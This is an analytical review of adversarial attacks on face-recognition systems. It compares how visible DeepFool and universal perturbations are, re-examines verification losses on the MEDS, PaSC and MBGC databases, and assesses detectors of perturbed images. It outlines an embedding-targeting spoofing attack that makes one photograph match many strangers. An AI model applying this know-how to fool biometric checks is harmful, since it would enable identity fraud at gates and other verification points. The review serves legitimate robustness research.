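If DeepFool's normal perturbation has an RMS change of about 0.3 grey levels, the five settings correspond to roughly 0.4, 0.6, 1.3, 11 and 150 grey levels before clipping. The ratings therefore support the claim that viewers can't see DeepFool's normal perturbations, and suggest that they wouldn't see slightly larger ones either. The ratings are weaker evidence about universal patterns, because the DeepFool settings go from about 1.3 grey levels to 11, with none near 5.

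Bonnet and colleagues also show larger perturbations, although they did not ask viewers to rate them. In some of their worst examples, fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 took changes of 7 to 10 grey levels, which they describe as clearly perceptible. An ℓ∞ universal pattern can come close to this range, since its limit allows an RMS change of up to 10.

### How well quality measures match the ratings

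Fezza and colleagues compared their viewers' ratings with three norms and 15 measures of image quality. The table gives five of the results. The linear correlation shows how closely a measure predicts the ratings after the researchers fit a curve to it, and the rank correlation shows how well it ranks the images in the same order as the ratings.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
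|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

They conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an attack is. The results clearly support this for the ℓ∞ norm, but less clearly for the ℓ2 norm. Of the 15 measures, only MAD had a higher rank correlation than ℓ2. PSNR had the same rank correlation as ℓ2 because, for images of equal size, it is the ℓ2 norm on a logarithmic scale. PSNR's linear correlation was higher only because the fitted curve suited that scale better.

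The wide range of distortions probably helped the ℓ2 norm, because almost any measure separates an invisible change from one that ruins the picture. Sen and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing perturbations that were all just noticeable. A good measure should give these the same value, but the median ℓ2 norm for the macaw image ranged from about 1,049 for projected gradient descent to 4,402 for a uniform shift of every value towards mid-grey. SSIM also failed the test. The ℓ3 norm, which gives large changes more weight by using cubes instead of squares, varied least but still varied a lot.

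The ℓ2 norm and PSNR are enough to show that DeepFool's perturbations are much fainter than universal perturbations, but they are less reliable for determining which of two similarly sized perturbations a viewer would notice first.

### Why equal norms can look different

A norm treats every pixel alike, although viewers notice changes more easily in some parts of a picture than in others. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. Participants noticed the change at a median of 62 grey levels when the values were scattered at random, and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. The shape of the altered area also matters. On the panda, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 grey levels and a change to the whole picture at 9.5, even though the second altered almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square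 stood out against the black-and-white fur.

Texture also hides changes, an effect vision researchers call masking. Suppose the values in a patch of smooth skin vary with a standard deviation of 1 grey level and those in a patch of hair with a standard deviation of 25. Adding an unrelated pattern with a standard deviation of 5 raises the skin's standard deviation to about 5.1, five times what it was, but the hair's only to about 25.5. The ℓ2 norm and PSNR are the same for both patches, but the pattern is much easier to see on the skin.

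SSIM partly accounts for this because it compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows. With the usual constants, it would be about 0.71 for the skin and about 0.98 for the hair, where 1 means identical. But SSIM can be a very poor measure of whether the important content of a picture has changed. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph. The result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while a copy with the right faces and some added noise had only 0.87.

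Sharif and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognize images altered by the same ℓ2 distance. They built two sets of adversarial images from small CIFAR-10 photographs, one starting from versions with a high SSIM and the other from versions with a low SSIM. Both sets were at an ℓ2 distance of 6 from the originals, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The 99 participants named the object correctly in 93% of the unaltered photographs, 89% of the first set and 57% of the second.

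That distance is an RMS change of about 28 grey levels, more than five times that of the ℓ2 universal pattern. The experiment also measured recognition, and people can recognize a picture even when they see that it is damaged. It therefore does not show that viewers would notice DeepFool's perturbations, and Sharif and colleagues say their results do not mean that earlier adversarial examples are visible. It does show that perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can do very different amounts of damage. Conversely, slightly rotating or shifting a small photograph can produce a huge ℓ2 distance while the picture looks almost the same.

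In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants viewed sets of up to 20 altered images and picked the five in each set that looked most like the original. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by the ℓ1 norm, so disagreement among participants alone does not explain the mismatch.

Measures based on neural networks can match viewers' judgments more closely. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between viewers' judgments and LPIPS computed with AlexNet. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing a network's internal responses to them. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the judgments better than the ℓ2 norm did.

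The choice of layer seems to matter, though. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Among just-noticeable changes to the macaw image, the median distance was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red dots. This makes sense because an attack is designed to change what the network computes, so its effect should be strong near the output. A face embedding also comes from near the end of a network, so a large shift in it does not mean a person would see a change in the photograph.

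An attacker can use masking deliberately. *Smooth adversarial examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020) describes perturbations that are smooth on flat parts of the image but can be noisy on textured parts and change sharply across edges. DeepFool does not adjust its perturbation in this way and relies on keeping it small. A universal perturbation cannot be adjusted to each photograph, because the same pattern is added to all of them and may fall on hair in one and a plain wall in another. Any regular structure in it is therefore most likely to show on smooth areas such as skin, sky and studio backgrounds.

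Poor image quality could make a perturbation harder or easier to see. Camera noise and compression marks may hide a pattern, but blur removes fine texture that would otherwise have hidden it. A sharp passport portrait has detailed hair, which can hide a pattern, but also a plain background, which makes one easier to see. Fezza, Sen, Sharif and their colleagues did not test how the quality of the original photograph affects what viewers notice, so we can't tell from their results whether perturbations are harder to see on a set like MEDS than on one like PaSC.

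## Face-verification tests on sets of different image quality

Researchers can test whether image quality matters by running the same attacks on several face databases and comparing how many same-person pairs still match. Goswami and colleagues published such tests on the PaSC and MEDS databases in 2018. The journal version, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), adds the MBGC database, two more attacks and an experiment in which the researchers shrank the photographs.

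### How the tests worked

| Database | Images | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaSC, frontal photographs | 4,688 | 293 | 2,344 images against the other 2,344 |
| MEDS, frontal photographs | 858 | 518 | Each image against every other |
| MBGC, still photographs | 34,729 | 570 | 10,687 images against 24,042 |

MBGC comes in two versions. In one, the eyes are 90 pixels apart and each JPEG file is 8 KB. In the other, they are 120 pixels apart and each file is 20 KB.

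The researchers first measured each system's GAR at 1% FAR on the original images. They then perturbed a random half of the images in a database and recalculated all the scores. This leaves about a quarter of the pairs with no perturbed image, half with one and a quarter with two.

The threshold must have risen when the researchers drew black grid lines on PaSC images, because VGG-Face's GAR fell from 31.2% to 3.2%. The untouched pairs kept their old scores, so at the old threshold they alone would have kept the GAR at or above about a quarter of its original value, or 7.8%. Pairs of different people probably received higher similarity scores once both pictures had black lines across them, so it took a higher threshold to hold false accepts at 1%.

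A universal perturbation could also raise the threshold in these tests, since every perturbed image carries the same pattern. An airport gate, however, keeps its threshold fixed. If a perturbation only raised the scores of different-person pairs, the gate would let more impostors through without rejecting more genuine travellers.

### DeepFool and universal perturbations on VGG-Face

Both kinds of perturbation clearly lowered VGG-Face's GAR on PaSC, but lowered it less on MEDS. Goswami and colleagues present these results in bar charts instead of tables, so readers can compare the two databases but can't get exact figures. In the text, they describe the effect on MEDS as smaller in one place and as "minimal" in another. They suggest that the perturbations' effectiveness probably depends on the images' resolution and inherent quality.

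The two papers give different GARs for VGG-Face on clean images, so the size of each drop depends on which paper is used. The 2018 paper gives 78.4% on MEDS and 54.3% on PaSC, while the 2019 paper gives 60.1% and 31.2%. The GARs under grid lines and the other visible distortions are identical in both papers.

The later figures are probably correct. The text of the 2018 paper gives VGG-Face's loss from grid lines on PaSC as 28.1 points, which fits a starting point of about 31%. Starting from 54.3%, the loss would have been 51.1 points. The gap between the two sets of clean figures is large enough to distort the comparison. If the 2018 chart combined the higher clean figures with perturbed results from the later setup, it would show a drop of 18 points on MEDS and 23 on PaSC even if the perturbation had no effect.

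A second problem is that, according to the journal version, the researchers computed the perturbations on ImageNet's object photographs and then applied them to faces. For the universal perturbation, this means adding a pattern designed to confuse an object classifier to a picture of a face. The description of DeepFool is ambiguous. The researchers may have run it on each face using an object classifier, or they may have added perturbations computed for object photographs to the faces. Either way, the DeepFool perturbations were not close to minimal for VGG-Face, because DeepFool never measured the distance to VGG-Face's decision boundaries.

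The tests therefore measure how well perturbations transfer from an object classifier to a face network. Some transfer is plausible because VGG-Face has the same design as VGG-16. Universal perturbations built on VGG-16 transferred well to VGG-19, but both networks had learned to classify objects. VGG-Face had learned to recognize people.

DeepFool's effect on PaSC is harder to explain. According to the 2018 paper, DeepFool and universal perturbations caused a drop equivalent to that from simple distortions such as grid lines. Yet DeepFool's perturbations for object classifiers change pixel values by only about 0.3 grey levels, and Goswami and colleagues also found that flipping the least significant bit of pixel values, a change of one grey level, had no effect on the deep networks. It would be surprising if an even fainter change, computed for a different network, did as much harm as black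 lines across the face. The perturbations may have been larger than in the original DeepFool experiments, or the object classifier and VGG-Face may be sensitive to similar patterns. Measuring the perturbations' norms and adding random noise of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

The perturbation may have had little effect on MEDS because it was designed for a network other than VGG-Face. If so, we can infer little from this result about how the same photographs would fare against an attack designed for VGG-Face.

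### Whether MEDS really has better photographs

All four deep networks tested had a higher GAR on clean MEDS images than on clean PaSC images. The commercial matcher, which does not use deep learning, had a higher GAR on PaSC (40.3%) than on MEDS (24.1%). Because the ranking of the two databases depends on the system, how the photographs were taken is a better guide to image quality than GAR.

*Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) describes MEDS, a collection of police photographs from the records of people who had died. Most were photographed at arrest, some on several occasions. The 858 frontal images show faces turned no more than 15 degrees to either side. About 70% of all images in the collection have only around 0.3 megapixels. The cameras and framing varied, and some pictures cut off part of the face. Poor lighting and extreme expressions also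 caused errors when the researchers used software to locate facial features.

The Point-and-Shoot Challenge (PaSC) was designed to be difficult. *The Challenge of Face Recognition from Digital Point-and-Shoot Cameras* (Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues, 2013) describes photographs taken with five consumer cameras at nine locations, indoors and outdoors, with people standing near the camera or far from it. Many pictures have motion blur, poor focus or bad lighting. The images measure about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, some 40 times as many pixels as a typical MEDS image, but the faces in them are often small. The median distance between the eyes is 68 pixels, less than in either version of MBGC, and the distance ranges from 15 to 476 pixels.

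Police photographs are usually much easier to match. Beveridge and colleagues cite a 2010 evaluation on mugshots and studio portraits in which the verification rate was 99.7% at a FAR of 0.1%. The commercial algorithm they tested on PaSC's still images reached only 22% at the same FAR. On frontal PaSC images at 1% FAR, it reached 55%, well above the 40.3% of the matcher that Goswami and colleagues used. The poor result that Goswami and colleagues got on MEDS may therefore be due more to their matcher than to the photographs.

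Judging by how the images were collected, MEDS is the more controlled set, with fewer blurred and distant faces, but Goswami and colleagues note that it has more extreme lighting than PaSC. Image quality alone may not explain why PaSC is difficult. In a companion paper with the same title as the one by Beveridge and colleagues, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013) report a pilot analysis suggesting that commonly proposed quality measures do not capture what makes the set hard.

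The two databases also differ in ways unrelated to image quality. PaSC's designers excluded comparisons between photographs taken on the same day and gave every person an equal number of images. Its frontal part has about 18,750 same-person pairs, spread evenly over 293 people. In MEDS, 262 of the 518 people have only one frontal or nearly frontal image, so they contribute no same-person pairs. The frontal and nearly frontal images of the others form 2,208 such pairs. More than half of these come from 27 people, including 153 from one person with 18 images. A small effect on MEDS could therefore reflect how the network responds to a few dozen faces.

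MBGC would allow a fairer comparison because it has the same still images at two sizes and compression levels, so the people, poses and lighting would stay the same. Resolution and compression would still change together, though. Goswami and colleagues report that attacks also substantially worsened verification on MBGC, and they show an example for VGG-Face on the 20 KB version. However, their chart for DeepFool and universal perturbations covers only MEDS and PaSC.

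### Pairs close to the threshold

A perturbation could do more harm on a difficult database even if it changed every score by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a perturbation lowers each same-person score by 0.1. A pair that scored 0.80 still matches at 0.70, but a pair that scored 0.55 falls to 0.45 and no longer matches.

Here are ten invented same-person scores from a set of sharp photographs and ten from a set of blurred ones:

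- Sharp: 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.57, 0.45, 0.38
- Blurred: 0.74, 0.66, 0.59, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30

Before the attack, eight sharp pairs and six blurred pairs match. The attack lowers every score by 0.1, and seven sharp pairs and two blurred pairs still match. The GAR falls by 10 points on the sharp set and 40 on the blurred set, even though every score drops by the same amount.

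This is a plausible explanation for the results on MEDS and PaSC, but it depends on how many pairs score just above the threshold, which cannot be determined from the GAR. Suppose the same-person scores in both databases follow bell curves of equal width, and a perturbation lowers every score by a quarter of a standard deviation. The GAR would then fall by about 8 points on MEDS and 10 on PaSC from the 2018 figures for VGG-Face, but by about 10 points on MEDS and 8 on PaSC from the 2019 figures. The order reverses because a bell curve has the most pairs near the threshold when the GAR is close to 50%.

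Under these assumptions, distance from the threshold alone would produce similar losses on the two databases. If the loss on PaSC were much bigger, its scores might be bunched more tightly just above the threshold, or the perturbation might lower them further or raise the threshold more. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by plotting the scores of same-person and different-person pairs before and after the attack.

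Which dataset looks more vulnerable also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original GAR. In the 2019 figures, GAR falls by 10 points on MEDS and 8 on PaSC, but the loss is about a sixth of the original GAR on MEDS and about a quarter on PaSC.

### Shrinking the MEDS photographs

The journal version includes one experiment that changes the images while keeping the people the same. Goswami and colleagues shrank the MEDS photographs step by step, applied the perturbations after each reduction, and tested VGG-Face. They measured

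relative adversarial GAR = GAR with perturbation ÷ GAR without perturbation

with both rates at 1% FAR. If the GAR at one size is 60% without the perturbation and 54% with it, the ratio is 0.9. A lower ratio means that the attack removed a larger share of the successful matches.

The ratio fell consistently as the resolution decreased. This is better evidence than the comparison between MEDS and PaSC because the people, poses, expressions and lighting did not change. It supports the narrower claim that these perturbations do more relative harm to VGG-Face when the images are smaller.

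The experiment varies resolution, which is only one aspect of image quality. Shrinking a sharp mugshot removes fine detail, but it does not add motion blur, compression artifacts or harsh shadows, or turn the head away from the camera. Focus and lighting can be good or bad in a photograph of any size.

The lower ratio also does not prove that the perturbations changed the scores more on small images. Shrinking probably reduces the GAR on unperturbed images too, and the bell-curve example shows that when this GAR is lower, the same drop in scores produces a lower ratio. Reporting the two GARs separately would help, but only the scores themselves would show whether the perturbations had a larger effect on small images.

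The perturbations may also have become stronger relative to the face. VGG-Face takes an input of fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. If a face is 672 pixels wide, the program shrinks it to a third of that width by averaging each block of nine pixels into one, which partly cancels out fine variations in the perturbation. If the face is 112 pixels wide, the program enlarges it, so every detail of the perturbation becomes twice as wide and keeps its strength. Jetley and colleagues saw the effect of shrinking on an object classifier, where shrinking images and enlarging them again undid most of DeepFool's label changes.

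This would apply only if the researchers added the perturbation before resizing the image for the network. An attacker who knew the network's input size could compute the perturbation at that size, and the advantage of large photographs might disappear.

PaSC could provide another test of resolution. Its designers photographed the same people from near and far so that researchers could measure the effect of distance. Comparing the losses for large and small faces within PaSC would avoid the differences in people and procedure that complicate a comparison with MEDS.

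### Grid lines, noise and black bars

Some easily visible distortions also reduced verification performance more on PaSC than on MEDS. Goswami and colleagues tested five such distortions on four deep networks and the commercial matcher. The table shows the 2019 VGG-Face figures for three of them.

| System | Database | Clean | Grid lines | Noise | Bar over the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | MEDS | 60.1% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 10.9% |
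| VGG-Face | PaSC | 31.2% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| OpenFace | MEDS | 66.7% | 49.5% | 43.8% | 16.4% |
| OpenFace | PaSC | 39.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| LightCNN | MEDS | 89.3% | 80.1% | 71.5% | 26.7% |
| LightCNN | PaSC | 60.1% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 24.4% |
| L-CSSE | MEDS | 89.1% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 27.3% |
| L-CSSE | PaSC | 61.2% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Commercial matcher | MEDS | 24.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
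| Commercial matcher | PaSC | 40.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% | 0.0% |

*GAR at 1% FAR.*

The grid has four to ten black lines, each one pixel wide. The noise flips the most significant bit in 3% of the pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%, which changes values by 128, 64 and 32 grey levels respectively. Together these flips change pixel values by an RMS of about 28 grey levels, more than five times the RMS change from a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000.

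Grid lines and noise lowered every system's GAR more on PaSC than on MEDS, both in percentage points and as a share of the clean GAR. For example, grid lines lowered LightCNN's GAR by 9 points on MEDS and by more than 35 on PaSC. The pattern is therefore not limited to small perturbations or to those computed from a network's gradients. An explanation that depends on DeepFool stopping at the boundary, or on the changes being faint, would be too narrow.

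The bar over the eyes lowered GAR more on MEDS than on PaSC for all four deep networks, so PaSC isn't more vulnerable to every distortion. L-CSSE's GAR fell by about 62 points on MEDS and 22 on PaSC. One possible reason is that the networks rely heavily on detail around the eyes, and sharper photographs have more of that detail for the bar to hide.

Scale may explain why grid lines and noise behave differently from the bar. The noise alters single pixels and the grid lines are one pixel wide, so both cover a larger share of a small face than of a large one. The researchers set the height of the eye bar in proportion to the distance between the eyes, so it covers a similar share of any face. This explanation fits the shrinking experiment and suggests that the face's size in pixels may matter more than other aspects of image quality. It remains a hypothesis because the databases also differ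 in focus, lighting and pose.

The 2018 paper also reports tests of a way to repair the damage. When a detector flagged an image as perturbed, the system smoothed the image with a median filter and switched off the parts of the network that distortions affected most. This raised VGG-Face's GAR on distorted images by about 10 points on both databases, from 30.5% to 40.6% on MEDS and from 14.6% to 24.8% on PaSC. LightCNN's GAR rose by about 20 points on MEDS and 10 on PaSC. All four results remained far below those for clean images, so the damage was hard to reverse even in the more controlled photographs.

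### Attacks aimed at the embedding

If good photographs protected a face network in general, they should also protect it against perturbations designed to change its embeddings. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) tested an attack of this kind, in which the attacker alters one face photograph so that a verification system matches it to as many different people as possible. Someone who enrolled such a photograph under their own name could let many others use that identity.

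The word "universal" has a different meaning here, because each perturbation belongs to one photograph, which then matches many people. With φ(x) as the embedding of an image x, the attack looks for a perturbation ν that minimizes

the average of ‖φ(x + ν) − φ(xⱼ)‖₂ over photographs xⱼ of other people

while keeping the ℓ∞ norm of ν within 10 grey levels. The program repeatedly draws a small batch of faces, adjusts ν to bring the photograph's embedding closer to theirs, and cuts back any pixel change above the limit. No class labels are involved. This avoids the weakness of attacks that stop as soon as the label changes.

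Amada and colleagues attacked four face networks, testing the perturbations on photographs of people whose images had not been used to build them. The test photographs came from VGGFace2 and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

| Network | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after | LFW, before | LFW, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 9.8% | 32% | 6.3% | 34% |
| VGG2 | 6.0% | 99% | 6.6% | 99% |
| InsightFace | 7.5% | 23% | 5.7% | 25% |
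| SphereFace | 11% | 66% | 6.7% | 58% |

*Average share of other people's photographs that matched the attacker's photograph, after 5,000 rounds of optimization.*

The VGG network has the same VGG-16 design and training collection as the VGG-Face model in the tests on MEDS and PaSC. After the attack, about a third of strangers' photographs matched, up from fewer than a tenth. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same limit of 10 grey levels for their ℓ∞ patterns. A perturbation of that size can therefore seriously damage verification when an attacker has white-box access to the face network and targets its embeddings.

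These results do not directly contradict the MEDS figures, because Amada and colleagues counted false matches, whereas the GAR measures correct ones. They also set the threshold at the equal error rate, which let through 6% to 11% of strangers even without an attack. A threshold at 1% FAR would have been harder to beat. They did not vary image quality. Beveridge and colleagues describe LFW as images taken by photojournalists and selected for publication, which suggests reasonably good originals, but Amada and colleagues reduced every face to 112 by 112 pixels.

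Results for the two collections differed by at most 8 percentage points within each network, but results differed by up to 76 points between networks. *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating the robustness of face recognition, also treats training data and network design as factors that can affect robustness. Testing image quality on VGG-Face alone therefore can't show how much quality would matter for another system.

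The perturbations transferred poorly from one face network to another. The best transfer rate was 10%, from InsightFace to SphereFace, but SphereFace already matched between 6.7% and 11% of strangers to the unaltered photographs, so the transferred perturbations may not have increased false matches at all. Failed transfer is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the weak effect on MEDS, where the perturbations came from object classifiers.

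Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish impersonation from obfuscation, in which attackers try to avoid matching their own identity. The GAR tests on MEDS and PaSC mainly concern obfuscation. The survey sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goal and measure of similarity, but not by the quality of the photographs. Five of the attacks it compares were designed for face recognition, and each computes a perturbation or physical disguise for a particular image. One of these, AdvFaces, trains a separate network to generate perturbations. Training requires access to the target network, but the trained generator can attack new photographs without it.

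Face networks have also improved since VGG-Face. Kilany and Mahfouz list its accuracy on LFW as 98.95%, compared with 99.83% for ArcFace, a later method that makes about a sixth as many errors. A more accurate network might leave fewer same-person pairs near the threshold and so be less sensitive to small perturbations aimed at something else. It might still be vulnerable to an attack on its own embeddings. Amada and colleagues' InsightFace model was trained with ArcFace, but after the attack it matched the altered photographs to roughly a quarter of strangers.

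## Tests of detectors on DeepFool and universal perturbations

The operator of a face network can try to detect perturbed images and reject them, instead of making the network robust to them. Goswami and colleagues built such a detector and tested it on the MEDS and PaSC images they had used for verification, with half of them perturbed.

### Measuring how far a face is from the average

The detector relies on the network's internal responses. When Goswami and colleagues plotted VGG-Face's responses to distorted faces, they saw that many filters, the small pattern-matchers that make up a layer, had mostly picked up the distortion instead of the face. The detector measures this in four steps:

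1. Run 40,000 clean faces from Multi-PIE, another face database, through the network and average every response in each layer.
2. Run a new image through the network and measure, layer by layer, how far its responses are from those averages.
3. List the distances, one per layer. VGG-Face gives 20 and LightCNN gives 13.
4. Give the list to a support vector machine (SVM), which labels the image clean or perturbed.

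An SVM learns from examples of both classes and fits the dividing surface that leaves the widest gap between them. Replacing it with a small neural network made the detector 20% to 30% less accurate.

Step 2 uses the Canberra distance:

distance = Σ |a − m| / (|a| + |m|), summed over all responses in the layer

Here a is the image's response and m is the average response. For example, if a layer has only two responses, with values (2, 0.1) for the image and (1, 0.3) for the average, the terms are 1/3 = 0.33 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.50, so the distance is 0.83. The weaker response contributes more, although it differs from its average by only 0.2 and the stronger one differs by 1. The straight-line distance would be 1.02, nearly all of it from the stronger response.

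The Canberra distance gives weak responses as much weight as strong ones, which should help detect a faint perturbation that slightly disturbs many responses. On MEDS, it gave at least 4.6% better accuracy than the ℓ1, ℓ2 and cosine distances.

The single distance computed for each layer measures how far the responses are from the average but not in which direction, so a perturbation and a harsh shadow could produce similar lists of distances. Clean faces also differ from the average because people look different and the lighting varies. Goswami and colleagues found that the detector wrongly flagged some very bright and very dark photographs, which they give as one reason for its lower accuracy on MEDS.

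A single layer provided most of the useful information. Using only the most informative distance, the VGG-Face detector correctly classified an average of 79.3% of MEDS images and 95.8% of PaSC images with grid lines, noise and the other visible distortions. With six distances, it reached 81.7% and 96.9%.

### Two rival detectors

Goswami and colleagues compared their detector with two methods from 2017. One of them, Bayesian uncertainty, by Feinman and colleagues, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. According to *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos, 2018), the method estimates uncertainty from the outputs of several networks with the same architecture and training data but different units dropped. A single network can replace them if it processes the same image several times with dropout on.

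Suppose the probability of the top identity is 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 in five runs on a clean face, and 0.52, 0.31, 0.66, 0.44 and 0.58 in five runs on a perturbed face. The wider spread suggests the second image is adversarial. A separate classifier learns how much spread to treat as suspicious.

Adaptive noise reduction, by Liang and colleagues, treats the perturbation as noise. It smooths the image and reduces the number of distinct pixel values, adjusting the strength to the image, then checks whether the network's label changes. A clean photograph should usually keep its label, while a perturbed one may return to the label it had before the perturbation.

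Both methods suit DeepFool in its usual form. A DeepFool image lies just past the decision boundary, so switching off some units or smoothing the image can easily change its label. In the face tests, however, Goswami and colleagues computed the perturbations on ImageNet photographs, so the perturbed faces may not have been near any of VGG-Face's boundaries. If they weren't, these methods would have lost much of the signal they depend on. The new detector relies only on an unusual pattern of responses, whether or not the label has changed.

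### Accuracy on attacks included in training

Goswami and colleagues trained a detector for universal perturbations on 10,000 clean and 10,000 perturbed faces from Multi-PIE. They trained the DeepFool detector on clean and perturbed versions of only 1,680 faces, five from each of 336 people. They tested the detectors on MEDS and PaSC, so no test photograph came from the training database.

The new detector was at least 11 percentage points more accurate than both rivals, except on DeepFool images from MEDS, where it led by just over 3 points. Goswami and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to MEDS's higher image quality. The margins were the same in the journal version, which added Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and EAD, a variant of it that also penalizes the ℓ1 norm.

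Goswami and colleagues report the leads more precisely than the accuracies, which appear only in bar charts. A lead of 3 points could mean 60% against 57%, or 98% against 95%, which would have very different consequences for an airport gate. The smaller training set may also have reduced the accuracy of all three detectors on DeepFool images, since they trained all three on the same data.

The test on universal perturbations may have been easier than it looks. Goswami and colleagues used VGG for these attacks because it was the only network for which the attacks' creators had provided pre-computed models. If Goswami's team added the same pre-computed pattern to every face, the SVM was tested on the pattern it had been trained to detect.

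Detecting DeepFool did not lead to a useful repair. In the journal version, Goswami and colleagues applied their repair method to the DeepFool images that the detector had flagged:

| Database | Clean | With DeepFool | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| PaSC | 54.3% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

*VGG-Face's GAR at 1% FAR.*

These figures are more exact than the bar charts of verification losses. They also make it less likely that the large drop on PaSC came from mixing two sets of results, because the MEDS score under attack matches the higher of the two published clean scores. On PaSC, the repair recovered almost none of the lost matches. Either the detector missed many of the perturbed images or the repair did not work on them, and the table does not show which. An operator could still reject flagged images, but that would not help with perturbed images the detector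 missed.

### Attacks absent from training

An operator cannot train a detector on every future attack, so Goswami and colleagues left one kind of perturbation out of training and tested the detectors on it. They treated their own visible distortions as a single kind.

| Attack left out | Database | New detector | Bayesian uncertainty | Adaptive noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | MEDS | 56.1% | 38.2% | 38.9% |
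| DeepFool | PaSC | 50.6% | 34.4% | 34.1% |
| Universal | MEDS | 53.4% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Universal | PaSC | 63.2% | 46.7% | 47.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | MEDS | 55.5% | 38.6% | 39.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | PaSC | 63.6% | 39.2% | 40.1% |
| EAD | MEDS | 59.2% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| EAD | PaSC | 62.7% | 42.1% | 42.2% |
| Visible distortions | MEDS | 58.1% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| Visible distortions | PaSC | 53.9% | 32.2% | 32.8% |

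*Share of images correctly classified as clean or perturbed.*

Half the test images were perturbed, so a detector that guessed at random, or one that called every image clean, would be right about 50% of the time. If we treat the images as independent, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 46.7% and 53.3% on the 858 images of MEDS, and between 48.6% and 51.4% on the 4,688 images of PaSC.

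The new detector's 50.6% accuracy for DeepFool on PaSC is therefore no better than guessing, and its 53.4% for universal perturbations on MEDS is barely better. Its 63.2% for universal perturbations on PaSC is clearly above chance, but the detector still misclassifies more than one in three images.

A detector can also fail on visible distortions. The VGG-Face detector classified at least 99.7% of PaSC images correctly when its training included these distortions, but only 53.9% when it had trained on the other four attacks. It seems to have learned how particular attacks affect each layer rather than a general difference between clean and altered faces.

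Goswami and colleagues' detector scores higher than its rivals throughout the table, and they conclude that it generalizes better. But the rivals' scores are not a reliable baseline, because all 20 are below 50% and most are too far below it to be bad luck. A detector with no useful information would score around 50%. One that scores 34% must have information that separates the two classes but assign the labels the wrong way round. Reversing every answer would turn the 34.1% that adaptive noise reduction scored for DeepFool on PaSC into 65.9%, well above the new detector's 50.6%.

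Reversing the rival methods' answers would not make them usable, because an operator would need labelled examples of the new attack to know to do so. The unfamiliar attacks may have moved the rivals' measurements in the opposite direction from the attacks in training, but the two rivals measure very different things and their scores never differ by more than 1.3 points. This suggests a common cause in how Goswami and colleagues trained or scored them, possibly an error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the new detector copes better with unfamiliar attacks, and the table gives little reason to rely on any of the three detectors against such attacks.

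### Image-quality scores as detectors

Goswami and colleagues tested a much simpler detector that checks only whether an image looks damaged. They tried three measures that need no clean original for comparison. BIQI uses wavelets, which describe an image's detail at different scales. SSEQ uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which breaks an image down into coarse and fine waves. The third measure was designed for faces. Each measure gave one score per image, which replaced the layer distances as the SVM's input.

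| Detector | MEDS | PaSC |
|---|---|---|
| Face-specific quality | 54.3–61.8% | 53.5–56.2% |
| BIQI | 63.2–66.6% | 47.4–61.0% |
| SSEQ | 38.1–44.4% | 16.1–51.4% |
| Adaptive noise reduction | 62.1–81.2% | 78.3–88.2% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 62.4–80.9% | 77.8–87.9% |
| New detector, LightCNN | 68.4–92.9% | 81.7–93.2% |
| New detector, VGG-Face | 84.4–86.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

*Lowest and highest accuracy across five visible distortions, all included in training.*

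None of the quality scores was a good detector, even for black bars and heavy noise. Goswami and colleagues found that the scores tended to pass distorted high-resolution images and flag undistorted low-resolution ones. Quality scores do not distinguish poor quality caused by the camera from poor quality caused by an attacker.

SSEQ's 16.1% accuracy for noise on PaSC is a different kind of failure, because the rule the SVM learned from Multi-PIE did not carry over to PaSC. Reversing the SVM's answers would give 83.9%, so the SSEQ score did separate most noisy images from clean ones. The low accuracy is therefore not evidence that SSEQ responds too weakly to noise.

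Detectors based on standard descriptions of texture were at least 25% less accurate than the new one. Rejecting every image in which a face-finding program could not locate a face would have missed about 60% of the distorted faces.

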